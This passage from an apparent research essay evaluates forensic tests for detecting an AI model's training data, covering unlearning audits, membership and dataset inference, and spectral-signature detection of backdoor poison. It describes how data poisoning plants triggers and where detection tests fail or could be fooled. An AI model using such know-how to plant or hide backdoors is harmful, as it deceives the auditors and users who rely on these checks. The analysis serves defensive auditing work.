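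Random-label, the method Zhang and colleagues favour, passes the split-half test almost as often as retraining, but its model still labels 98.6% of the forgotten images correctly. This casts doubt on the method, which may have disturbed the activations enough to pass while keeping much of what the model learned from those images. Its results also varied a lot between runs. When the model had to forget 5%, the average pass rate at the final layer was 79%, with a standard deviation of 26 points. Unroll was also less consistent than the paper's text suggests. Zhang and colleagues put its pass rate below 5%, but their results show 24% at the final layer and 7% at the penultimate one when the model had to forget 20%.

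The retrained model also gives a rough estimate of the false positive rate. It never trained on the forgotten images, but 13% of the sets were classified as training data at the final layer and 6% at the penultimate layer.

Random-label also did well in a different kernel test. In *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) made a CIFAR-10 classifier forget ten images, then tested whether its outputs were closer to those of a retrained model or the original. Of the four approximate methods they tried, only random-label passed. This only weakly supports the earlier result, because they used simplified versions of the methods and warn against ranking them on these results.

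Their more useful finding for an auditor is that a standard test of whether two models' outputs have the same distribution can raise false alarms. It flagged even models that they had retrained from scratch without the ten images, merely because those models used a different batch size or half as many training steps. Ribero and colleagues avoid this by comparing distances to the original and retrained models, but the auditor then needs a retrained model.

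Two other papers also use retrained models as a reference. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that a model's outputs can look as though it has forgotten while recoverable traces remain in its activations, and that evaluators should compare those activations with a retrained model's. *RULER* (2026) applies its measures to both image classifiers and masked language models, which fill in missing words.

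*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) shows why it helps to compare an unlearned model with one retrained without the deleted data. After Random-label unlearning of a whole class, a simple classifier trained on the model's frozen activations could still identify that class. A classifier trained on the retrained model's activations could too, because features learned from other classes were enough. Without this comparison, an evaluator might have mistaken those general features for a trace of the deleted images.

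The split-half test's main practical advantage is that it doesn't require retraining. It is also fast. With 512-entry activations, checking 100 sets of 1,000 images took about 22 seconds on one graphics card, plus less than a second to run the images through the network.

### Images that shared a batch

One small experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to testing gradient coupling itself. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 units to sort 10,000 artificial data points, each with 10 features, into two classes. Networks usually train on small batches of examples, with one weight update for each batch, and the batches change on every pass through the data. Zhang and colleagues instead used fixed batches of 64 points, so the same points always shared an update. If sharing updates makes activations dependent, points from the same batch should show more dependence than points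 from different batches.

They did (p = 2.11 × 10⁻⁵⁴), and the gap widened as training went on. This is a better comparison than the image experiments, because the network trained on all the points and only the grouping differed. The widening also suggests that training contributed to the gap.

This p-value has the same weakness as the earlier one. If it again comes from shuffling the same points, it shows that one group of points scored higher than another almost regardless of the pairing, but not that other batches would behave the same way. A network can also amplify a chance difference between two groups as it trains. Repeating the experiment with many batches, and then with the same points reassigned to new batches, would settle the matter with fairly little effort.

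### From random images to poisoned text

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published results from the split-half test on poisoned data or on a language model. The closest work on language models is *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), which uses HSIC to measure dependence between a model's internal representations and text tokens. Its pairs are real because each representation has its own token, but the paper aims to make a model unlearn rather than to find out what it was trained on.

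In the image experiments, the candidate and reference sets were random draws from similar pictures, so they differed in little except whether the network had trained on them. Poisoned examples, however, are not a random draw. The 250 gibberish documents of Souly and colleagues, for example, would probably produce different activations from ordinary web pages in any model, even one that had never trained on them. Comparing them with ordinary reference sets could therefore indicate that a model had or had not trained on them for reasons unrelated to training.

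A fair comparison would need two reference sets that look like the poison, one that the model was trained on and one that it was not. For the unseen set, the auditor could write new documents with the same phrase and fresh gibberish. For the trained-on set, the auditor would need similar documents already known to be in the training data, and an auditor who had those would hardly need the test. Zhang and colleagues propose that a third party could prepare reference sets and require the developer to include them in training. This could work for ordinary data, but few developers would agree to add poison to a model they meant to release.

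The number of examples is also a problem, because those 250 documents are fewer than the smallest image sets, which gave the weakest results. Later training might hide the signal too, since Zhang and colleagues concede that their test may detect ordinary forgetting as well as deliberate unlearning. If a model learned a backdoor early and then trained on a lot of clean data, it might keep the backdoor, but the test might classify the poisoned set as unseen.

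An auditor with the base model could run the same candidate set through both models and compare the two HSIC distributions. This would avoid some of these difficulties by keeping the content fixed. Zhang and colleagues suggest something similar for ranking unlearning methods but did not try it. Even with this comparison, fine-tuning on other documents with the same trigger could raise the candidate set's HSIC, just as the step on x1 changed the output on x4 in the three-weight network.

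## Does the split-half test measure coupling, or only how spread out the activations are?

The split-half test often distinguishes training images from unseen ones, but the reason is unclear from its scores. Zhang and colleagues credit the gradient updates that training images share. In their appendix, they try to prove that a set used in training must have a positive HSIC, while an unseen set has an HSIC of zero. The proof contains an error, and a short calculation suggests that the test responds to a simpler property, how far apart a set's activations lie. No reply or replication seems to have been published by early December 2026, so this is not an established finding, but readers can check the calculation using only averages and a little algebra.

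### A term that should have cancelled

The proof begins with the first-order rule, by which training moves the activation for an input x by about J(x) · Δθ. Zhang and colleagues split the total weight change into two parts:

Δθ = Δθ_S + Δθ_rest

Δθ_S comes from the candidate set's own examples and Δθ_rest from all the other training data. The split-half test then draws one example at random from each half of the candidate set and computes the covariance between the two activation changes. This covariance is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it is zero if the changes are independent.

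Multiplying out the product gives four terms. The proof correctly sets the three that contain Δθ_rest to zero. The two examples are independent draws, and after training Δθ_rest is a fixed list of numbers, which can't make independent draws dependent. But Δθ_S is also fixed after training, so the term that contains only Δθ_S should be zero as well.

Zhang and colleagues get a different answer by dividing Δθ_S further, into the contributions of the two halves. In terms where the same half's contribution appears twice, they subtract the product of the averages and get zero. They omit this subtraction in terms that combine both halves' contributions, and call what remains "non-vanishing".

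A small example shows the effect of leaving out the subtraction. Suppose Δθ_S is the single number 1, so that each activation changes by J. Let J be 1 and 3 for the two examples in one half, and 2 and 6 for the two in the other. The four pairs have products of 2, 6, 6 and 18, which average 8. The average changes in the two halves are 2 and 4, and their product is also 8. The covariance is therefore 8 − 8 = 0, but without the subtraction it would be reported as 8.

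Every input passes through the same weights, so the two halves of any set, seen or unseen, share both Δθ_S and Δθ_rest. The intuition behind the proof, that both halves share the "fingerprint" Δθ_S, therefore doesn't distinguish the training set from an unseen one. The claim might hold if the training set itself were treated as random, since the weights would then make its members slightly dependent. That would require a different proof, because this one explicitly holds the set and the weight change fixed.

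The test may work, but the difference between training and unseen images in the experiments still needs an explanation.

### Where the 200 values come from

In the HSIC formula, K contains only similarities between examples in the first half, and L contains only similarities between examples in the second. The auditor links the halves only by pairing their examples in order, and the shuffling makes that order random. The distribution of the 200 values therefore depends only on how the activations are arranged within each half.

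The average over all possible shuffles has a simple formula. Write K̃ for HKH and L̃ for HLH, the two centred tables. The entries of a centred table add up to zero, so its off-diagonal entries add up to minus its trace (the sum of the diagonal). A random shuffle matches each diagonal entry of K̃ with a random diagonal entry of L̃, whose average is tr(L̃)/n. It matches each off-diagonal entry of K̃ with a random off-diagonal entry of L̃, whose average is −tr(L̃)/(n(n − 1)). Adding up the products gives tr(K̃) · tr(L̃)/(n − 1). HSIC divides this by (n − 1)², so

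mean HSIC = tr(HKH) · tr(HLH) / (n − 1)³

With the Gaussian kernel, every example has a similarity of exactly 1 to itself. The trace of HKH is then (n − 1)(1 − k̄₁), where k̄₁ is the average similarity between different examples in the first half. The same holds for the second half, which gives

mean HSIC = (1 − k̄₁)(1 − k̄₂) / (n − 1)

We can check the formula on the earlier example of two clusters, A and B. Each half has four activations, which form six pairs, and two of those pairs are alike. So k̄ is 1/3, and the formula gives (2/3)²/3 = 4/27. We can also calculate the average directly. The second half has six possible orders. Two of them, AABB and BBAA, give an HSIC of 4/9, and the other four give 0, so the average is again 4/27.

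Gretton and colleagues derived nearly the same expression in 2007, with n in place of n − 1 because they scale HSIC slightly differently. They use it as a baseline, the HSIC expected when the two sides are independent, which a true pairing should exceed. The split-half test instead compares the baselines of different sets.

A candidate set of 1,000 images has 500 in each half. If the average similarity is 0.60 in both halves, the mean HSIC is 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. If the similarity is 0.65, the mean is 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. The mean is about 31% higher at 0.60 only because the activations are somewhat further apart, since the calculation doesn't involve coupling.

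Even smaller differences would show up. Gretton and colleagues' formula for the variance of HSIC under independence implies that, for a network that sorts images into ten tight, evenly spaced classes, the shuffled values have a standard deviation of roughly 16% of their mean. In Zhang and colleagues' illustration, a training value exceeded an unseen one about 69% of the time. A mean only about 11% higher for the training images would produce that result, and average similarities of 0.60 and 0.62 would give a difference of that size.

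The baseline is above zero because the usual HSIC formula compares each sample with itself, as *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) explains. Those self-comparisons are on the diagonals of K and L, which stay aligned under every shuffle.

This baseline has misled researchers before. Some had reported that large networks, even ones trained on different kinds of data, were converging on a common way of representing the world. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that several popular similarity scores are positive even for unrelated representations, and that these chance scores grow as networks get wider. It proves that the expected squared size of the cross-covariance between two independent representations, with d₁ and d₂ features of unit variance, is d₁d₂/(n − 1). This is the formula above with a simpler kernel, since d₁ and d₂ are the total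 variances of the two representations. When Gröger and colleagues used scores from shuffled data as the zero point, the apparent convergence largely disappeared for measures of overall structure, but agreement about which examples are near neighbours remained.

### Why training images might spread out more

Training makes a classifier confident about the classes of its training images. It is less confident about some unseen images, and their activations may fall between classes. Training images from different classes would then lie further apart, on average, than unseen ones. This would lower the average similarity among training images and raise their HSIC.

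Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran (2024), in *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks*, prove something close to this for a special case. They study two-layer networks that sort inputs into two classes, where the inputs have so many features that the training examples are nearly at right angles to one another. If such a network has converged to the kind of solution that long training tends towards, then with high probability it outputs exactly m or −m on every training example, where m is a fixed margin. Its outputs on fresh examples from the same source are much closer to zero, so a test of spread could tell the two sets apart. The theorem concerns outputs rather than hidden activations, but they found similar behaviour in experiments with deeper networks and handwritten digits.

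Another effect of training, called neural collapse, works against this. Late in training, the last-layer activations of training images from the same class tend to bunch together. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that this happens in many settings for training images but not for test images. But *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) cites another study that found it in test images too. If only training images bunch together, their smaller spread within each class would lower their HSIC.

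Separation between classes can easily outweigh tighter bunching within them, because with ten equal classes about 90% of pairs come from different classes. As an invented example, suppose training images have an average similarity of 0.95 within classes and 0.56 between them, while unseen images have 0.85 and 0.63. The overall averages are then 0.60 for training images and 0.65 for unseen ones, so the training images are more spread out overall even though they are more tightly bunched within each class. Zhang and colleagues don't report the real numbers.

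Activations may be more spread out for training images than for unseen images in ordinary classifiers, but the reverse may be true in some other networks. *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks* (2025) studied a network trained by contrastive learning, in which a model learns without labels to match altered versions of the same image. As training went on, unseen images consistently had longer activation vectors than training images. Length isn't the same as spread, but longer vectors can be further apart.

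The spread explanation fits much of what Zhang and colleagues found. A network with random weights should not spread out some images more than others, and it showed no clear difference. Scores also tend to rise as a network fits its training images more closely than unseen ones. Between 10% and 80% of the way through training on Tiny-ImageNet, the gap between training and test accuracy grew from 6 to 33 percentage points, while the F1 score rose from 0.66 to 0.92. For AllCNN on house numbers, the gap grew from zero to 6 points and the score from 0.49 to 0.62. The explanation fits the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 less well, because the gap stayed at about 6 points from 20% of the way through training onwards, but the score rose from 0.61 to 0.95. However, accuracy is a crude guide to spread, since a network can push its training images further apart without changing any of its predicted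 labels.

Spread could also explain why Random-label unlearning did well on the test even though its models still classified almost all the forgotten images correctly. Training on random labels may have lowered the models' confidence on those images and drawn the images' activations closer together, without changing many predictions.

It also suggests another reason why the split-half test beats the maximum mean discrepancy and the Wasserstein distance on small sets. Those two measures compare whole clouds of points in 512 dimensions, and a comparison that depends mainly on average similarity may be less noisy.

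The statistic clearly carries information about which images the network trained on, whether it measures coupling or spread. Someone checking whether a model has forgotten a random sample of ordinary images may not care which of the two it measures.

The difference matters a lot for poisoned data, because the trigger that poisoned examples share may make their activations unusually similar. Suppose the 250 gibberish documents of Souly and colleagues had an average similarity of 0.90, while reference sets of the same size drawn from ordinary text had 0.60 if the model had trained on them and 0.65 if it had not. With 125 documents in each half, the poisoned set would have a mean HSIC of about 0.00008, compared with 0.0013 for the seen reference set and 0.0010 for the unseen one. Because the poisoned set's value is closer to that of the unseen set, the test would probably classify the documents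 that planted the backdoor as unseen. Greater similarity among the poisoned examples would strengthen the evidence for this wrong answer.

### How many observations are there?

The mean formula also shows why the paper's very small p-values prove little. All shuffles of one set have the same k̄₁ and k̄₂, and therefore the same long-run average. With enough shuffles, any two sets with different averages would give an arbitrarily small p-value.

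*Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) named this mistake. Pseudoreplication means testing for an effect with repeated measurements that are not independent, or without repeating the treatment. Hurlbert found it in 27% of 176 experimental studies, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests. A teaching page from the University of Texas at Austin gives the example of a trial that assigns teaching methods to whole schools but counts every student as a separate observation. In the split-half test, the set of images is like the school, and the shuffles are like its students.

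Drawing many candidate sets helps only if they contain different images. When only 5% of the CIFAR-10 data is held out, the sets of 2,000 unseen images overlap heavily. Each set contains at least four-fifths of the held-out pool, so its average similarity will be close to that of the whole pool, and the test result will rarely change from one set to the next. For unseen images, the near-perfect score in that setting is therefore based on little more than one independent result for each of the five networks. Holding out 20% leaves enough images for five sets of 2,000 with no overlap.

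### Experiments that would settle it

The easiest check is to compute the average similarity within each candidate set, without HSIC, and see whether this average alone separates training sets from unseen ones as well as the full test does. If it does, the shuffling is unnecessary.

Researchers could also match the spread, either by choosing training and unseen sets with equal average similarity or by adjusting the bandwidth for each set. For example, they could set the bandwidth σ to the median distance between activations in each set, so that two activations that far apart have a similarity of 0.61. Zhang and colleagues tried the median rule, but apparently with one bandwidth for each dataset and network, which doesn't remove differences in spread between sets. If matching reduced the scores to chance, spread would explain the original result. If the scores stayed high, the cause would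 have to be some finer feature of how the activations are arranged within each half, because the shuffled values contain no other information.

An unbiased version of HSIC would remove the baseline. PyTorch's *Source code for ignite.metrics.hsic* includes one, so it would take little work to try:

HSIC_u = [ tr(K₀L₀) + s(K₀) · s(L₀) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · s(K₀L₀) / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3))

Here K₀ and L₀ are K and L with zeros on their diagonals, and s adds up all the entries of a table. In the two-cluster example, the formula gives 2/3 for the two orders that match and −1/3 for the four that don't, which average to zero. The average over all shuffles is zero for every set, however spread out it is. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) uses the unbiased version inside a similarity score that normally has a maximum of 1, and reports that shuffled pairs scored no more than 0.00054.

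Switching to the unbiased version of HSIC isn't enough by itself, because the split-half test compares whole distributions, and the width of the shuffled distribution also depends on how spread out the activations are. To detect coupling, HSIC needs meaningful pairs, which the fixed-batch experiment could supply.

If each group in that experiment had 200 HSIC values, the p-value implies that points from the same batch scored higher than points from different batches about 95% of the time. Sharing updates might have changed how spread out a batch's activations were, in which case the test measured a difference in spread caused by coupling. But the groups could also have differed in spread by chance.

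A better design would use all the batches. The 10,000 points fill 156 batches of 64. Researchers could split each batch in half and pair each point in one half with a point in the other, which gives 4,992 pairs in total. They would then compare the HSIC of this true pairing with the values from shuffled pairings, as Gretton and colleagues intended. If the researchers had assigned points to batches at random, an HSIC higher than nearly all the shuffled values would be good evidence that shared updates make activations dependent. They should repeat the experiment with new batches and new starting weights. Even a clear positive result would at first apply only to fixed batches, because ordinary training reshuffles the batches on every pass, which spreads any such effect thinly over the whole training set.

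## What do other forensic tests add when the suspect data is at hand?

An auditor who has a candidate set can check how well the model predicts each example instead of measuring dependence among the activations. Privacy researchers have used this simpler evidence on the same problem for about a decade. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so an unusually low loss suggests that the model was trained on that example.

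Membership inference uses such evidence to decide whether a model trained on a particular example. Dataset inference does the same for a whole set of examples by combining many signals that are each too weak to use alone.

### Evidence from a single example

The simplest membership test labels an example as seen if its loss is below a threshold. This can mislabel unseen text that any language model would predict easily, such as a standard copyright notice. Better tests estimate what the loss would have been if the model had not trained on the example, and compare that estimate with the actual loss.

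A formula behind the theorem of Smorodinsky and colleagues shows how this difference relates to gradient coupling. In the two-layer networks they study, long training turns the weights into a weighted sum of the training examples' gradients. The output for any input x is then

f(x) = ½ · Σ λ_i · y_i · K(x, x_i)

The sum runs over the training examples, y_i is the label of example i (1 or −1), λ_i is nonnegative, and K is the gradient kernel at the final weights. Each term links x to another example, which is gradient coupling, except that when x is itself a training example, one term is the kernel of x with itself. The inputs in this setting are nearly orthogonal, so the coupling terms are small and the self-term stands out. The evidence of membership therefore comes from an example's effect on itself, and coupling only makes that evidence harder to detect.

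Poisoned examples that share a trigger are strongly coupled. Suppose a larger version of the earlier three-weight network starts from zero and trains on 250 inputs, each with one feature of its own and one shared trigger feature, until every output is 1. A fresh input with the trigger and a new feature then gets an output of 250/251, or about 0.996. With only two training examples, the output would be 2/3. A membership test on the network trained on 250 inputs could hardly distinguish the real poisoned examples from imitations. That makes it harder to prove that a developer used particular documents, but it could help an auditor who has only examples similar to the poison.

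Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, compared activations and gradients as evidence that a model was trained on a given example. They trained a separate attack network on examples they knew to be in or out of the model's training data. For CIFAR-100, these were 25,000 training images and 5,000 unseen ones. They then tested the attack network on other examples, half of them from the model's training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

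| Data and target network | Final output only | Outputs of all layers | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 74.2% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 62.2% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 67.7% | 67.7% | 74.3% |
| Hospital records, fully connected | 63.0% | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| Shopping records, fully connected | 67.6% | 67.6% | 73.4% |

Using hidden activations as well as the final output barely improved the attack, while adding gradients improved it by up to 6.6 points. Nasr and colleagues explain that training pushes the loss gradient for each training example towards zero, and that a gradient has millions of entries in which seen and unseen examples can differ. The result is discouraging for finding a trace in activations, but the attack judged each example separately and would have missed any dependence between examples.

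They also attacked fine-tuned models. They trained networks on 60% of the training data, fine-tuned them on the rest, and gave the attack the networks from before and after fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, the attack distinguished fine-tuning images from unseen ones about 71% of the time, and from the original training images 62–63% of the time.

Image classifiers usually train on the same images many times, but a language model may process most of its pretraining text only once. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested how much this matters. They pretrained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion weights, which is small by today's standards. Each reference model trained on a random half of a fixed pool of web text, so about half of them had trained on any given text. For each text,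 the attack compares the target model's loss with the losses of the reference models that trained on it and of those that did not.

Even with 128 reference models, the attack was weak. Hayes and colleagues report an AUC between 0.55 and 0.70 for models trained once on a typical amount of text for their size. The AUC is the probability that a random training text gets a higher score than a random unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. For one of these models, 287 of the 1,000 highest-scoring texts were not in the training data.

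The attack worked better when the model had trained on the same data more than once. Training a small model for two passes over half the data, instead of one pass over all of it, raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. In another model, the AUC reached 0.80 after ten passes. A secret fine-tune that repeats a small dataset may therefore be easier to detect than poison in a pretraining corpus.

### Pooling weak signals

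Suppose training shifts an example's score by 0.05 standard deviations. A random training example would then outscore a random unseen one 51.4% of the time, which is useless for judging a single document. The average of 2,000 independent scores, however, has a standard error of only 1/√2,000, or about 0.022 standard deviations. The shift is more than twice as large:

z = 0.05 × √2,000 ≈ 2.2

A result this high would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. This assumes that the auditor knows the exact average score of unseen text. If the auditor must estimate it from another 2,000 examples, z falls to about 1.6. Similar documents also provide less information than independent ones. With an average correlation of 0.01 between scores, z would be about 0.5 even if the auditor knew the unseen average.

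The 250 gibberish documents of Souly and colleagues might still be enough for a strong attack. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest AUC that Hayes and colleagues found for their one-pass models corresponds to a shift of about 0.17 standard deviations. Over 250 independent documents, that shift gives a z of 2.6. But the auditor would have to pretrain 128 reference models to get this result.

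In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) developed a method that takes less compute. The auditor needs a suspect set and a comparison set that the model certainly did not train on, and splits each set in two. For every text, the auditor computes 52 membership scores, such as the model's loss and how much adding typos changes it. The auditor fits a linear regression on the first part of each set to learn which scores separate suspect from unseen texts, then applies it to the second part and uses a t-test to check whether the suspect texts still look more like training data.

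Maini and colleagues tried this on Pythia, a family of open language models, using the 20 subsets of the Pile, Pythia's training text. With 1,000 examples, the method detected training on all 20 subsets at p < 0.1, and about 100 examples were enough for more than half of them. It gave no false positives when they compared two unseen sets.

The threshold of 0.1 is stricter than it sounds, because Maini and colleagues repeat the test on ten random splits and combine the p-values as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀). Ten p-values of 0.01 combine to 0.096, which only just passes. The absence of false positives still leaves some doubt, because a test with a 14% false positive rate would produce none in 20 independent comparisons about 5% of the time.

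The auditor needs the model's loss on each text, but not its weights or activations. The auditor also needs a second set of texts from the same distribution as the suspect set, which is harder to get because it must have been kept private so that nobody could have trained on it. Maini and colleagues suggest that a novelist could use unpublished drafts.

### When the two sets differ for other reasons

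Pooling makes any difference between two sets easier to detect, whatever its cause. If the suspect texts are 0.05 standard deviations easier to predict because of their style, z is also 2.2.

The popular benchmark WikiMIA shows how this can mislead researchers. It uses Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as training examples and pages about events from 2023 onwards as unseen ones. A well-known membership attack had an AUC of about 0.7 on it. Maini and colleagues replaced the older pages with Wikipedia text that the Pythia models had not trained on, and the AUC was still 0.7. When they compared seen and unseen pages from the same period, the AUC fell to about 0.5, which is chance level, because the attack had been detecting the age of the text.

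Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, went further and ignored the model. A simple classifier that looked only at which words each WikiMIA text contained identified 94.7% of the supposed training examples at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack, which used the model. Such "blind" methods beat the best reported attacks on all eight benchmarks that Das and colleagues examined. Even a one-month gap between texts left clues. Research papers posted in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a marker for one conference's submissions.

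Before running a membership test, an auditor can use little compute to train a blind classifier, one that has no access to the model, to tell the candidate set from the reference set. If it separates them easily, a positive membership result is weak evidence that the model was trained on the candidate set. The gibberish documents would fail this check against any ordinary web text.

*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports false positives on blog posts even when the same author wrote both the suspect and unseen sets, because each post has its own subject and vocabulary. The paper proposes generating the unseen set instead, using a language model that imitates the suspect documents.

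Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested these methods under more realistic conditions. They tried to determine whether 25 language models had trained on particular benchmarks, which are sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. They used the methods' default settings, and only 201 of 335 results were correct, though better tuning might have helped.

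Zarzecki and colleagues tested the method of Maini and colleagues on matched samples from the Pile, and it was right in 28 of 32 cases. But it wrongly flagged the training portions of two benchmarks as training data for all three sizes of Ai2's OLMo 2. Zarzecki and colleagues suspect this happened because the training and test portions differ in difficulty or style. The method also missed real training data. For instance, it did not detect a set of medical exam questions in any of the medical models they tested for it. Using generated comparison text gave correct results in only 12 of 32 cases when the generator had 2,000 documents to learn from, and in 23 when it had nearly the whole collection.

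They also tested CoDeC, which comes closer to measuring a relation among examples. It puts one example from a dataset in front of another and checks whether the second becomes easier to predict. The first example usually helps if the dataset is new to the model, but may not help, or may even hurt, if the model already knows this kind of text. On the Pile, CoDeC gave unseen text from the training sources nearly the same scores as the training text itself. It labelled all 32 samples as training data, though half were not. The scores seem to depend more on what the examples share than on whether the model trained on them, as with the gradients that Fort and colleagues compared.

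Dependence within the training data has a similar effect. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, sorted records into clusters and drew the training examples and the unseen ones from different clusters. In some cases, standard attacks then identified the training examples perfectly, even when noise had been added during training to protect privacy. Poisoned documents form such a cluster. A membership test might detect them very well, but would probably also flag documents that merely resemble them.

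Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. Ribero and colleagues compared models' outputs using a measure that ignores outputs unless they are more than about 1.1 times as likely under one model as under the other. Even with this allowance for small differences, in every trial the measure falsely flagged a model retrained with half as many steps. Yet it flagged a model with some weights removed in only 10% of trials, even though that model remained closer to the original than to a properly retrained one. Their relative test, which compares a model's distance from the original with its distance from a properly retrained model, got both cases right every time. An auditor checking for a secret fine-tune should expect the same difficulty, because a difference between two models doesn't reveal which data caused it.

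### The order of the training data

Developers usually shuffle their training data, so the order of the documents is unrelated to their content. A test based on this order therefore does not need a matched set of unseen documents. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a test to determine whether one language model derives from another. The test works because later training partly overwrites what a model learned earlier, so the model tends to assign higher probability to documents from late in training.

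The tester needs the original model's training documents in order. The test has three steps:

1. Measure how probable each document is under the suspect model.
2. Subtract its log-probability under an unrelated model, to allow for documents that are easy for any model to predict.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the result and the document's position in training.

If the suspect model is independent of that training run, any correlation is due to chance, and the distribution of chance correlations is known. The tester can therefore set the false positive rate exactly, whatever the documents contain. The split-half test, which uses arbitrary pairs, does not guarantee this.

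The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but large samples make them easy to detect. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that others had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models, and the p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. The three weakest results came from small models whose fine-tuning had badly damaged their ability to predict ordinary text. The test also revealed an error in public documentation. One widely used Pythia model was documented as trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates, but its probabilities correlated with the data order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

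The test also works through a chat service, since the tester can estimate probabilities from the words the model produces. It is harder to run when the tester has only text from the suspect model. One version needs several hundred thousand words or word pieces of that text. Another needs only a few hundred, but the tester has to repeat the last part of the original training several times on reshuffled data.

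Of the existing tests for language models, this one comes closest to detecting a trace of examples the model trained on together. But it detects when a document appeared in training, not which other documents shared its update. It is also weak for small sets. The z-score is roughly the correlation times the square root of the number of documents, so 250 poisoned documents with a correlation of 0.1 would give a z of only 1.6. A tester who has the ordered log also already knows what was in the original training.

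The test is more useful for identifying the base model behind a secret fine-tune, which an auditor needs in order to compare activations before and after fine-tuning. It works only for base models whose developers have kept the order of the training data and will share at least part of it. Some independence tests instead compare two models' weights directly, which requires access to both sets.

A developer could also prove what it trained on. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a protocol in which the developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. A verifier can then check the developer's account of the training, partly by relying on models' tendency to overfit temporarily to data they have just trained on. In experiments, the protocol caught a wide variety of attempts to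 cheat. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that it does not apply when the data isn't fully known before training, as in reinforcement learning, which is one way a hidden objective can arise. The protocol also wouldn't reveal poison that the developer had overlooked, because an honest record of the training data would include it.

### Guessing what to test

All the tests of a candidate set require someone to supply the set. This is easy in a copyright claim, because the author has the book. An auditor looking for covert data might get a set from a whistleblower or an earlier attack, but otherwise has to guess.

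Guessing which data to test produces false alarms. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 innocent sets and one that the model did train on, at p < 0.01. About ten innocent sets will test positive, so even if the test detects the trained-on set, only one of about 11 positive results will be correct. To keep the chance of any false alarm at about 1%, the auditor would have to require p < 0.00001 for each set. With a shift of 0.05 standard deviations, and assuming that the unseen average is known, this raises the number of examples needed for an even chance of detection from about 2,200 to about 7,300. Large candidate sets might contain enough examples, but a stricter threshold doesn't prevent false alarms from sets that differ from the reference data in style or subject.

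The bigger difficulty is that none of the guesses may be close. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word triggers, far too many to write a candidate set for each, and triggers based on meaning can't be listed exhaustively. Broad guesses about subjects are more manageable, and an auditor could write sample conversations on a few hundred sensitive topics. But the auditor could catch the fine-tuned Llama model that subtly favours Russia's interests only if those topics included Russia.

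## Do poisoned examples stand out in the activations of the model they trained?

An auditor who has the whole training set can test every example in it. But membership tests can't pick out the poisoned examples, because clean and poisoned examples should both test positive.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) proposed the best-known method still used to search for poisoned examples in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. In the attack they studied on image classifiers, the attacker takes images of one class, say planes, adds a small mark such as a single coloured pixel, and puts them into the training set labelled as another class, say birds. A network trained on this data labels a plane with the mark as a bird, but labels ordinary planes correctly.

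### One class, one direction

The search goes through the training set class by class:

1. Train a network on the suspect data, poison included.
2. Run every example labelled "bird" through the network and record its activation at a late layer.
3. Subtract the average activation from each one, which centres them on zero.
4. Find the direction in which the centred activations vary most. This is the top singular vector of the table that has one centred activation in each row.
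5. Score each example by the square of its centred activation's extent along that direction.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, do the same for the other classes, and train a new network on what remains.

The auditor has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples and then removes one and a half times that many from each class.

Suppose activations are single numbers, and a class has 90 clean examples at 0 and ten poisoned ones at 10. The average is 1, so each clean example scores 1 and each poisoned one scores 81.

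Real activations have thousands of entries, and poison shows up only if it shifts them in a common direction. The mark alone distinguishes a plane labelled "bird" from the thousands of planes labelled "plane", so training should strengthen the network's response to it. Gradient coupling contributes to this, because marked images produce similar updates and clean images do little to counteract them. The result is a spectral signature, an unusually strong direction of variation within one class. Tran and colleagues offer this strengthening as an intuition, without proof, but they found that the same calculation on raw pixels failed to separate the poison. Neither the length of the activations nor their extent along a random direction separated it well either.

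The split-half test is supposed to measure dependence between examples, but a spectral signature is a cluster of examples that share a feature. If an auditor draws two images at random from the bird class, their activations are independent, however far the poisoned group lies from the clean one. A new image with the same mark should also score about as high as the poisoned images, even though the network never trained on it. That would make the score unreliable for testing membership, but it isn't a problem for detecting poisoned data.

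### How far apart must the groups be?

Tran and colleagues prove a lemma about when the top direction is sure to separate the two groups. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class and Δ the difference between the average clean activation and the average poisoned one. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. Separation is assured if

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The share matters because of how the poison adds to the variance of the class. Along the line between the two averages, it adds

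ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²

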